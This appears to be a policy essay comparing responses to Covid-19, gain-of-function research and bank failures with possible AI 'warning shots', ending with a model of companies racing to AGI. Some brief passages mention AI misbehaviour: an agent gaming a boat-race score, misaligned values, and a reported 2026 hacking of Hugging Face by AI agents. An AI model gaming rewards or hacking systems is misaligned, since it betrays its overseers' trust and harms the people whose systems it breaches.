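Another commenter doubted that weak systems would reveal every cause of misalignment. An AI system might value humans in the intended way until it learned that humans are made of atoms, and then apply its idea of a human in some unexpected way. Shah expected such problems to show up in systems less general than people, if they arose at all. He also thought a lot depends on how broadly people interpret a failure. In one well-known case, a system trained to score points in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting boosts instead of finishing the race. Researchers who learn only how to fix that game will be unprepared for the next failure, but the broader lesson that AI systems can exploit a badly written scoring rule applies to much stronger systems.

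Shah's argument assumes that the causes of misalignment will stay the same, and Krakovna's assumes that institutions will treat AI roughly as they treated the virus. Both assumptions could be true, because understanding a problem doesn't help if nobody acts on it. After Shah granted that authorities had failed at familiar tasks, his optimism depended mostly on their having more time.

A third commenter thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas people will see AI at work around them as they see cars. Krakovna answered that the response in 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, and that countries' preparedness before the pandemic was a better parallel for slow takeoff. She also doubted that seeing AI at work would make people agree about its dangers, since if every home had a robot, some owners would point out that theirs had never tried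 to take over the world.

If preparation is the right comparison, the years since the pandemic are better evidence than the pandemic itself. Governments have had more than five years to prepare for another one, with the last still recent and a list of known precautions available.

### Preparedness after the pandemic

President Biden's Build Back Better plan of 2021 originally included $30 billion to prepare for pandemics, but negotiators dropped it. In 2022 the White House asked for $88.2 billion, which Congress didn't approve. By one count, about $770 million of new money followed, less than 1 per cent of the request.

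| Plan | Amount sought or promised | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build Back Better, 2021 | $30 billion | Dropped in negotiations |
| White House request, 2022 | $88.2 billion | About $770 million |
| EU health emergency authority, 2022 to 2027 | About €4.5 billion | Over €3 billion by late 2025 |
| US agencies' estimate of need, 2027 to 2029 | $53.3 billion | About $20 billion if funding stays flat |

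The United States has a regular preparedness budget, which accounts for the $20 billion in the last row. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the estimate the agencies released in July 2026. Most of the increase would go to the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops and buys vaccines, drugs and tests. It would get $33.2 billion over three years instead of $5.3 billion. Annual funding for the national stockpile of emergency supplies would rise from $750 million to $2.1 billion in 2027.

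Agencies have an interest in asking for more money, and Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the document lacked a cohesive plan of action. But the estimate exceeds flat funding by only about $11 billion a year. By the earlier estimate, Covid-19 cost the country $16 trillion, so the extra money would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a repeat by 0.07 percentage points.

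The main US preparedness law has also partly lapsed, since its core authorities expired in 2023. On 24 November 2026, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill to renew them, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026).

Since 2025 the government has also cut research on messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, the best-known vaccine technology of the pandemic. These vaccines cause the body to make a fragment of a virus, and scientists can design one within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence. In May 2025 the US health department, HHS, revoked Moderna's contract, worth nearly $600 million, to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. In August HHS began winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert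 F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, argued that these vaccines don't protect effectively against infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and promised to move the money to other kinds of vaccine.

Paul Offit, a vaccine specialist quoted in AJMC's *RFK Jr Axes $500 Million in Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025), called the decision "just wrong" and warned that it could leave the country vulnerable in a future pandemic. The vaccines' protection against infection fades within months, but they prevented a great many deaths, and a country needs speed most against a new virus. The two decisions affected projects worth almost $1.1 billion, more than the $770 million of new money, although some of the 22 projects were only proposals.

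The main international result is the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty that the World Health Organization's governing assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Countries had decided in December 2021 to negotiate it. The treaty cannot take effect until countries finish an annex on sharing pathogens, as Reuters' *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Amid Pathogen Sharing Dispute* (2026) explains. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

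Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* describes the dispute over the agreement's annex. Developing countries had to wait for Covid-19 vaccines while rich countries bought up the supply, and African countries now want manufacturers to sign binding contracts. The European Union fears that the wrong rules would discourage research. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) reports a new deadline of May 2027, with the option of a special session in 2026. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported a warning about delay from one of the treaty's architects. Two months later, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that countries had reaffirmed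 the 2027 target. The United States has stayed out of the treaty.

Some governments did learn from Covid-19. Ethiopia's health minister told a meeting at the 2026 assembly that the pandemic had led to major investment in laboratories, oxygen systems and staff, which strengthened the country's response to later outbreaks. The European Union has given its new authority most of the money it promised, although the yearly sums have fallen. The failure is clearest in the United States, so human nature alone can't fully explain it.

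### Why the response was weak

People close to the US government blamed fatigue. Officials had already spent enormous sums on Covid-19 and had other priorities. The public may also have wanted to think about something else, as many British people did after years of argument over Brexit. Fatigue fits what happened in 2021 and 2022, but it ought to wear off, so it is a weaker explanation for the largest cuts to vaccine research, which came in 2025.

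Those later events give better support to polarisation as an explanation. One person who had heard about fatigue in government didn't remember hearing much about polarisation, but in 2025 a health secretary with a long record of opposing vaccines decided to end the mRNA projects. The bill to renew the preparedness law has sponsors from both parties, so polarisation explains the hostility to one kind of vaccine better than it explains the general shortage of money.

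Covid-19 also had no villain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the attacks of 11 September 2001 provoked a stronger response than climate change partly because people could blame Osama bin Laden. The evidence is a contrast between a few events, and others don't fit the pattern. Governments worked hard to fix the year 2000 computer bug and they pay to track asteroids, though neither threat has a villain.

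The agencies best placed to argue for prevention were busy with the crisis. By one account from the field, organizations working on global health security didn't look beyond Covid-19 until about the middle of 2021, and by then the opportunity had gone. The late start of the treaty talks supports that account, but the $30 billion is evidence against it, because it was in the president's plan while the pandemic was still raging. Its supporters had enough access to get it onto the agenda, but no large group of voters defended it when negotiators started making cuts.

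A simpler explanation is that politicians get little credit for prevention. Some reportedly told one specialist that nobody would thank them for a pandemic that never happened, and that they would be blamed for one that did. This is hearsay, and it doesn't explain why Europe did better, but it does explain how funding could get onto the agenda and then be dropped. Politicians would have the same incentive with AI.

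### Whether a warning shot would change much

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of superintelligence, treated the aftermath of Covid-19 as a practice run for AI. In early 2021 he urged effective altruists to do everything they could to get governments to act sensibly on biological risks. His main test was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadlier to study them. He thought a ban should be fairly easy because the work is often publicly funded, few people have a stake in it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. By 2022 he saw no ban coming, and he concluded that a warning shot probably wouldn't change much for AI either, since the commercial interests are enormous and the danger is harder to demonstrate.

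Critics replied that governments succeed at some hard tasks and fail at some easy ones. They acted strongly after 11 September, and the United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. One of Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have, and after Covid-19 they had not even matched their past best.

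Others thought Soares had given up too early. Campaigners often expect to spend six to ten years on a major law. Arnold Ventures, an American foundation, spent eight years and $100 million on a campaign that helped give Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, the power to negotiate drug prices. The objection was fair in 2022, but the American record since then has weakened it. In Britain, by contrast, one person who had worked on pandemic policy found it easy to influence and was disappointed that more people hadn't tried.

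Companies might react to a warning even if governments do not. One reader suggested that a warning shot could lead the frontier companies to focus more on safety or agree to slow down, which might give researchers a couple of extra years without any new law. A company can move staff and chips much faster than nearly 200 countries can finish a treaty. Soares's defender also had more hope for the best companies than for the best governments. But companies have investors and rivals, and OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent shows how easily a voluntary commitment can go unmet. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 has since tested whether companies react to warnings.

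One forecaster put numbers on the whole chain of events:

- a 75 per cent chance of at least one warning shot
- a 50 per cent chance that people working on AI safety have a good plan for it
- a 35 per cent chance that they have the influence to get the plan adopted
- a 5 per cent chance that the plan then makes the difference between catastrophe and a good future

Multiplied, these give 0.66 per cent, which the forecaster considered fairly high for any single way of reducing the risk. The numbers are quick guesses, but they show why the forecaster was pessimistic. If the plan and the influence were both certain, the total would still be only 3.75 per cent, because the forecaster doubted that even a well-executed plan would be enough.

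*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists what an event needs to be an effective warning. It has to be vivid, sudden and surprising, and happen early enough to leave time to act. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a workable policy ready.

A pandemic caused with an AI system's help would be vivid and sudden, but people might never connect it to AI. Scientists still haven't settled where Covid-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of it. The attacker could spread the work across several accounts, or use a model that no company monitors. The outbreak might speed up AI development, because people would want AI's help to find vaccines and drugs. A cyberattack on fuel or power supplies would be easier to trace to AI, but people are used to such attacks and would probably demand better AI for defence.

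The essay favours an immediate halt to frontier development, and its criteria reflect that aim. Suppose an AI-assisted outbreak led governments to pay for wastewater monitoring and cleaner indoor air while AI development continued. That response would not meet those criteria, but someone worried mainly about engineered pandemics could reasonably call it a success.

*Warning Shots* (2026), a separate essay, argues that politicians don't need a disaster before they take AI risk seriously. They could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives weren't clearly at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else. The essay predicts that once they understand this, they will take the threat as seriously as a possible war. It cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, because governments recognised their power before anyone had detonated one.

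Neither Covid-19 nor nuclear weapons offers a reassuring comparison. Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister, was in intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, yet his government still delayed action against the Alpha variant that December. Governments that recognised the power of nuclear weapons raced to build them. The essay's claim that concern about AI has grown very quickly in 2026, without mass deaths, is better supported. One commenter doubted that reasoning would make people concerned but thought a vivid fictional scenario could, without a real disaster.

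Before an event happens, people also need a way to interpret it. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* gives its author's own experience as an example. ChatGPT convinced the author that AI would surpass humans within a lifetime, but only after years of thinking about what such a system would mean.

Institutions need preparation too. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, countries agreed on two binding treaties within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts, its members came from both sides of the Cold War, and nobody could dispute where the fallout came from. WHO also existed before Covid-19, but countries disagreed about the origin of the virus and about what they owed one another. Their pandemic treaty remains unfinished five years after they agreed to negotiate it.

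### What to fund before a shock

Anyone who agrees with Shah has good reason to fund the study of misalignment in current systems, because the findings should still apply to stronger ones. Krakovna's argument supports work that helps governments notice warnings and act on them, such as monitoring, emergency exercises, and careful investigation of small AI incidents.

Soares's view counts against any plan that works only if governments behave much better than usual, so it favours technical research and changes inside companies. MIRI has nonetheless called for a halt to frontier development, which would require government action. The two positions are compatible only if persuasion can get governments to act when a shock would not. *Warning Shots* is optimistic that it can, and its view implies that money should go now to explaining the danger to voters and leaders.

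Another option is to prepare for the shock itself. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that governments usually regulate in response to events, so rules that look impossible today may become possible after an incident. It adds that almost nobody is working on what to do then. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion website to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that the world isn't ready to make full use of a warning. Drafting rules in advance costs little compared with technical research, so even a small chance of needing them could justify the expense.

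Technical research can't wait in the same way, because it takes years. A funder who waits for a shock is relying on it to come before the catastrophe, to release money for prevention, and to leave enough time to finish the research. If each of these had a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones happened, waiting would work one time in eight. The American response to Covid-19 suggests that the chance of a shock releasing money for prevention may be well below 50%.

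The argument for waiting is that early money can prepare people for the wrong danger, as the experience of SARS partly did, and that later researchers will have more advanced systems to study. A funder can allow for this by keeping some money in reserve and spending the rest on work useful against many versions of the problem. Scientists spent decades developing mRNA technology without knowing which virus it would be used against, and in 2020 emergency money helped turn it into a working vaccine in less than a year.

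## Two fields that changed course after danger: virus research and banking

In 2022 Soares saw no sign that the United States would ban gain-of-function research. In July 2026 the government announced that it would stop funding the most dangerous kind. That is narrower than a ban on the research, and it came six years after Covid-19 began, so it is only partial evidence against his pessimism. Bank regulators moved much faster after the 2008 financial crisis. Within eight months of the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, they told ten of the largest US banks to find another $75 billion to cover possible losses.

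### Bird flu and a voluntary pause

The dispute over virus research began in 2011 with two studies of H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Two teams altered it so it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Defenders of such work argue it shows which changes to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the virus would escape, or that someone would use the published results to do harm.

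*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the rules that followed. An official advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out some details. In March 2012 it changed its mind and supported full publication of the revised papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other. In January 2012, the studies' lead authors and 37 colleagues had agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and ended it in January 2013, a month before the US health department issued rules for funding the research.

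The researchers paused this work because of argument alone, since no accident had happened. It probably helped that only a few dozen people needed to agree. But they also decided when to start the work again.

The 2013 rules required officials above the funding agency to review each project. Epstein thinks the rules' most important condition was that the virus being studied could plausibly arise in nature. If it couldn't, studying it would protect almost nobody, and the laboratory would be the only likely source of an outbreak.

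### The funding pause of 2014

In 2014 US government laboratories reported a series of mistakes. They had shipped live anthrax bacteria in place of inactivated samples, contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1, and found vials of smallpox virus that should have been gone 35 years earlier. On 17 October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. (MERS, like SARS, is a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus.)

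The pause stopped 21 projects, but officials had exempted 10 of them by the time it ended in December 2017, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. BuzzFeed News' *The US Government Just Lifted A Ban On Making Deadly Viruses* describes an exempted project to develop a form of MERS that infects mice, so that researchers could test drugs and vaccines on the animals. The project's leader had permission by January 2015, about three months into the pause. Some bird flu experiments, the kind that had started the dispute, stayed blocked.

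The National Institutes of Health notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* gives the laboratory accidents as the reason for the pause. None of them involved a virus that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous. Critics had been pressing for action before the accidents. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* describes a December 2013 letter in which 56 scientists asked the European Commission for an analysis of the risks and benefits. Scientific American interpreted the pause as a White House response to renewed lobbying, and quoted a microbiologist who called it "a knee-jerk reaction".

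The accidents probably explain the timing of the pause, but not why it targeted flu experiments. A mistake with anthrax would naturally lead to better handling of anthrax, and the government did tell its laboratories to stop and review their safety procedures. The same mistake became a reason to stop funding flu experiments only because people had already spent several years arguing about bird flu.

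### What the pause did to the research

The pause held up grants until the government had a new policy. The published figures count projects but don't track the money, so they don't show whether the blocked funds went to safer work. The policy that replaced the pause in 2017 favoured safer work by requiring applicants to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long criticised these experiments, saw this as a loophole because only a dangerous experiment can answer some questions, such as whether a natural strain could become much more contagious, and those experiments would meet this requirement.

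There is also little evidence that the pause drove research abroad. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the 2011 studies, works in the Netherlands, and the American pause held up his proposals too. A country that pays for research elsewhere can stop some of it by withholding money. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on research that adds or removes functions in pathogens, and scientists with US affiliations contributed to about half of them. An American funding rule therefore affects much of the field but may leave nearly half of it untouched.

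Some foreign work continued with American money because officials decided the pause didn't apply to it. NIH reached that conclusion about a coronavirus project at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH has since said that the viruses in that project were too different from the Covid-19 virus to have produced it. The origin of the pandemic is still unsettled.

Scientists disagreed about how much the pause had held back useful research. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, argued that dangerous strains will evolve anyway and that researchers need to stay ahead of them. Lipsitch replied that the experiments had "done almost nothing" to prepare the world for a pandemic. The most obvious medical loss was small, since the MERS project got its exemption quickly. Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that Francis Collins, then director of NIH, called the 11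 projects that never got exemptions "probably obsolete". That could mean that scientists had managed without them, or that the researchers on those projects had lost three years.

### Four reviews in seven years

The 2017 system covered federally funded work expected to create a pathogen that would both spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease. A panel in the health department had to approve such projects. Collins didn't consider this a significant change, because NIH had kept assessing and funding some of the experiments throughout the pause.

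The panel reviewed four projects in seven years. It approved two after changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of another, and rejected the last. Epstein reports that the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a separate survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 answers indicated that the respondent's institution did research that might create such pathogens. Several of these respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. But if even a few dozen institutions did this research, the system was missing most of it.

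The rule was hard to apply because a scientist had to predict what an experiment would produce, and the funding agency had to agree that the prediction was worrying enough for a review. Both had reasons to decide that no review was needed. Much also depended on how people defined gain-of-function research. In a well-known Senate argument in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, insisted that it hadn't. Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that required the panel's review.

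### From review to a funding ban

Covid-19 revived the debate, and in December 2022 Congress told the White House to set a policy for all federally funded research of this kind. The policy, published in May 2024, widened the definition of covered research and removed earlier exemptions for vaccine development and disease monitoring. It also dropped the condition that the virus must be a credible source of a future pandemic, a change Epstein regards as the policy's biggest flaw. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) found that critics and defenders of the research were both mostly pleased with it. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, although he disliked how little the public would learn about the projects under review.

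That policy was due to start on 6 May 2025 but never took effect. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains. The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" immediately. The White House missed the deadline, and one person interviewed by Reason (2025) saw no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out nearly 11 months late.

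In the meantime, NIH had to decide which projects to suspend without a settled policy. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might fall under the order, then removed the ones they judged acceptable. A senior official overruled the staff and had them submit the full list, according to an NIH statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

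The suspensions affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, many of them for basic studies seeking drug and vaccine targets. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The 2014 pause had stopped about half as many projects, all on three kinds of virus.

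The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies to every kind of pathogen. The government won't fund an experiment that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or weakening the effect of a vaccine. A single review body has to assess projects that might meet both conditions. It may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers state that the rules don't apply to their work. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

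The ban still has two large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded research, which the government can't stop without Congress, although institutions that receive federal money must report any such work. It also allows research done only on computers, including the design of new pathogens, unless foreign entities of concern are involved. The White House plans to monitor how AI affects this area. Epstein had already warned that AI design tools might eventually let people create a pathogen that isn't a modification of any existing one.

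Lipsitch thinks agencies could apply the new policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who had welcomed the 2024 version, believes the new one is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. A microbiologists' society quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* warned that the policy would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. The policy called for the review body to be in place by mid-October 2026 and guidance for universities by mid-November. The 2025 suspensions continue until both are in place.

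Covid-19 doesn't fully explain the ban. The pandemic kept the subject in the news, but under President Biden it led to a review system, and the ban came from an administration that favoured the lab-leak theory. Soares had expected a ban to be easy because few people have a stake in the research. But many of the projects the ban held up had little to do with pandemics, and Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for years, supported it only cautiously.

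### How capital requirements limit growth

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, mostly customers' deposits, and partly with its owners' money, which regulators call capital. When borrowers fail to repay, the owners lose their money first. A bank with $5 of capital for every $100 of loans can therefore lose $5 of every $100 it has lent before it owes more than it has.

A capital requirement sets the lowest ratio of capital to loans a bank may have. The bank can still lend the capital out, but the rule limits how much it can grow. With $10 billion of capital, it can make $200 billion of loans if the requirement is 5 per cent, but only $100 billion if it is 10 per cent. If 6 per cent of the loans go bad, the larger bank loses $12 billion and fails. The smaller one loses $6 billion and survives, but it gives up some profit in good years.

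Regulators also weight each asset by its risk. A loan to a company usually counts in full, and a US government bond counts as zero. After 2008, the international rules known as Basel III raised the share of these weighted assets that banks had to match with common equity, the kind of capital that absorbs losses most reliably.

| Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | Around the crisis | After the reforms |
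|---|---|---|
| International minimum | 2% | 4.5% |
| General buffer above the minimum | None | At least 2.5% |
| Surcharge for the largest US banks | None | 1% to about 4.5% |
| Ratio the large US banks actually had | 5.5% (early 2009) | About 12.5% (2017), 13.4% (end of 2024) |

The last row is approximate because the groups of banks and the definitions changed over the years. Even so, large US banks can now absorb more than twice as much in losses per dollar of risk as they could before.

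Banks argue that higher capital requirements make loans more expensive and push lending towards less regulated firms. In *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013), the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig replied that most of this cost is an illusion. Owners' money looks expensive mainly because governments tax debt lightly and tend to rescue failing banks, so taxpayers bear part of the cost of borrowing. They wanted capital of 20 to 30 per cent of all assets, without weighting for risk, which was well above what the reforms after 2008 required.

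### Stress tests and supervisors inside the banks

A capital ratio measures a bank's condition today, so regulators added a test of how it would cope with a severe recession. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, makes up a scenario with high unemployment and falling house prices. It estimates what each bank would lose and earn, then checks how much capital would remain. A bank that starts with a ratio of 12 per cent and loses 4 points in the scenario ends at 8 per cent.

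In the first stress test, in 2009, regulators examined 19 banks and published the results for each. Ten had to raise a total of $75 billion, and the Treasury promised to supply the money if private investors wouldn't. That promise made the results easier to believe, because regulators could admit that a bank was weak without causing its collapse. The tests later became annual, and a poor result could stop a bank from paying its shareholders. In 2014 the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's plan to increase its dividend and buy back shares. Since 2020 the fall in a bank's capital ratio during the test has largely determined the size of its capital buffer, so a gentler test directly lowers its capital requirement.

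The largest banks also have government examiners who work in their offices all year. Examiners were there before 2008 too, and they didn't prevent the crisis. A 2009 review by the finance professor David Beim, requested by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the New York Fed's examiners deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. The Federal Reserve then enlarged its teams and set up a national committee to compare the biggest banks with one another, so that judgments no longer depended on a single team that knew one bank well.

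Examiners can still miss a great deal. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a set of trades, although dozens of examiners worked in the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had omitted information about the trades from its reports to them. Even examiners who work inside a bank rely on it for much of their data, unless the law entitles them to the original records and somebody has time to read them.

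### Ten years later, the rules loosen

In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks, with support from both parties. Since the crisis, banks with more than $50 billion in assets had automatically faced stricter standards. The new law raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide what to require of banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve relaxed its requirements for most of them in 2019. It also gave up its power to fail most large banks in the stress test for poor planning alone.

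Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, to about $210 billion, and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic on 1 May. These were three of the four largest bank failures in US history.

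Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, led its review and partly blamed the loosening. Without it, Silicon Valley Bank would have faced stricter rules on cash reserves and earlier stress tests. Supervisors had also become less forceful. They had 31 unresolved complaints about the bank when it failed, roughly three times as many as for similar banks. Randal Quarles, who had led the loosening, rejected the criticism.

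The capital rules were partly to blame, even in their stricter form. Silicon Valley Bank reported a capital ratio of about 12 per cent at the end of 2022, well above its requirement, because the rules let it leave out the losses on its bonds. Those losses were nearly as large as its capital. The stress tests probably wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because their recession scenarios in those years assumed falling interest rates.

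The failures had less effect on the rules than the 2008 crisis did. In July 2023 regulators proposed raising the largest banks' requirements by about 16 per cent. The banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements, and in 2024 Barr offered to cut the increase to 9 per cent. Regulators never adopted either version. In March 2026, under new leadership, they proposed rules that would modestly lower the requirements.

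Other changes have already taken effect. In November 2025 regulators eased the leverage ratio, a simpler capital requirement that ignores risk weights, for the largest banking groups. Their subsidiary banks can hold over $200 billion less capital, but most of it has to stay within the group, and the parent companies' requirements fell by only about $13 billion. Supporters reasonably argued that the old rule discouraged banks from buying safe government bonds. The Federal Reserve also planned to cut about 30 per cent of its supervision staff in Washington by the end of 2026. It has proposed averaging stress test results over two years and letting banks see and comment on its models. Critics worry that banks that know how the test works will adjust their investments to do well on it.

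### What made a rule last

Large American banks still have more than twice the capital ratio they had in early 2009, even though regulators have since loosened the rules. The rules on virus research changed much more abruptly. The government stopped 21 projects and then exempted nearly half of them. It then ran a review system that assessed about one project every two years, and later banned a category so broad that the ban delayed research on tuberculosis.

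Part of the difference is that a capital requirement is a number. Everyone can see when it falls by a point, and banks, regulators and critics can argue about that point while leaving the rest in place. To change a rule about what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, officials have to rewrite the definition, and changing a few words can bring dozens of projects under the rule or exempt them. The number still has to measure the real danger, and at Silicon Valley Bank it failed to do so.

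The Wuhan grant shows that a numerical limit is hard to enforce when the funder cannot check compliance. NIH required the laboratory to stop and report back if any modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. But NIH had no examiner in the laboratory and relied on reports from EcoHealth Alliance, the American organization that held the grant. In 2021, NIH accused EcoHealth of failing to promptly report a result that should have led to further review. NIH also asked for the laboratory's original records but never received them.

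Inspectors' access is useful only if somebody can act on what they find. Supervisors knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but didn't force the bank to correct them. In virus research, the main penalty has been the loss of federal money, which works well against universities but hardly at all against companies that never applied for any. The 2026 policy strengthens inspection and enforcement by adding audits and a five-year penalty, but a researcher who makes one false declaration still has at most a one in four chance of being audited in a given year.

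Neither field found a way to protect its rules from a change of government. The day before the 2024 virus policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Bank capital rules have more protection, because they rest partly on laws and an international agreement, and because investors now expect large banks to hold plenty of capital. But Congress weakened the banking law ten years after the crisis, when the economy was growing and the largest banks had passed their stress tests for several years.

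## The argument that capability progress decides the outcome

Bank regulators could raise capital requirements because they had authority over every large American bank at once. Many people think nobody has comparable power over AI, and that the outcome will depend on how capability advances rather than on how companies and funders divide their research. They usually rely on some mixture of three claims:

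- Competition and growing compute set the pace, so lessons from past shocks can't change it.
- Safety research needs capable models, both to study and to do the work, so capability has to come first.
- Faster progress lowers the total risk.

The claims have different premises and fit together less well than people tend to assume. For example, if nobody can change the pace of progress, advice to speed up is as useless as advice to slow down.

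### Why rivals might set the pace

The claim about competition assumes both that being first is worth a great deal and that no company or country can make its rivals hold back. Some American officials talk as if both were obvious. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes defence secretary Pete Hegseth's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

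Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the logic of racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argue against it. If two countries both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper about the United States and China, starts from a similar game and ends with the two countries sabotaging each other. Repeated play often helps rivals cooperate, but in that paper it makes matters worse.

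### A race between companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model how companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes an existential catastrophe, or "doom", but delays the AGI. Only one company can win, but doom caused by any company harms them all.

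The companies are in equilibrium when none of them would gain by changing its own split while the others kept theirs. A small version of such a race, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how this works:

- Identical companies share a fixed pool of resources equally, and each puts a share x into speed.
- If the whole pool went into speed, AGI would take one year on average. At a share of x it takes 1/x years.
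- The chance that the winner's AGI causes doom is also x.
- Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others. Doom costs every company 1.
- Companies discount the future at 5 per cent a year.

With n companies, each company's expected payoff when AGI arrives is (1 − x)/n − x, where (1 − x)/n is its chance of winning safely and x is the chance of doom. Before AGI arrives, that payoff is worth only x/(x + 0.05) as much, because the company has to wait for it.

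A little more speed gives a company more wins, each worth 1 − 2x after allowing for doom. It also makes all its wins riskier, which costs another 2x, and it ends the race sooner. The company stops adding speed when the net gain equals the value of the race it would be ending:

1 − 4x = x/(x + 0.05) × [(1 − x)/n − x]

| Companies | Chance of doom | Average wait for AGI | Each company's payoff when AGI arrives |
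|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 8.6 years | 0.77 |
| 2 | 21% | 4.7 years | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 3.7 years | −0.08 |
| 10 | 30% | 3.3 years | −0.23 |

In their own model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that splitting the same resources among more companies makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. They also found that above a critical number of companies, here three, the companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. A fourth company can't escape the danger by quitting, because the others' AGI could still cause doom. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

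This could explain why some chief executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. A rule that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful, so an executive can sincerely want the rule and still refuse to slow down alone.

A planner running three such companies for their joint benefit would count doom as a loss to all three and wouldn't care which won, so the planner would put only 7 per cent of the resources into speed. The chance of doom would fall from 25 to 7 per cent, the average wait would rise from 4 years to 14, and all three companies would be better off. A government would also have to count everyone else, who would share in both the benefits and the harm of AGI, so its best pace could be faster or slower.

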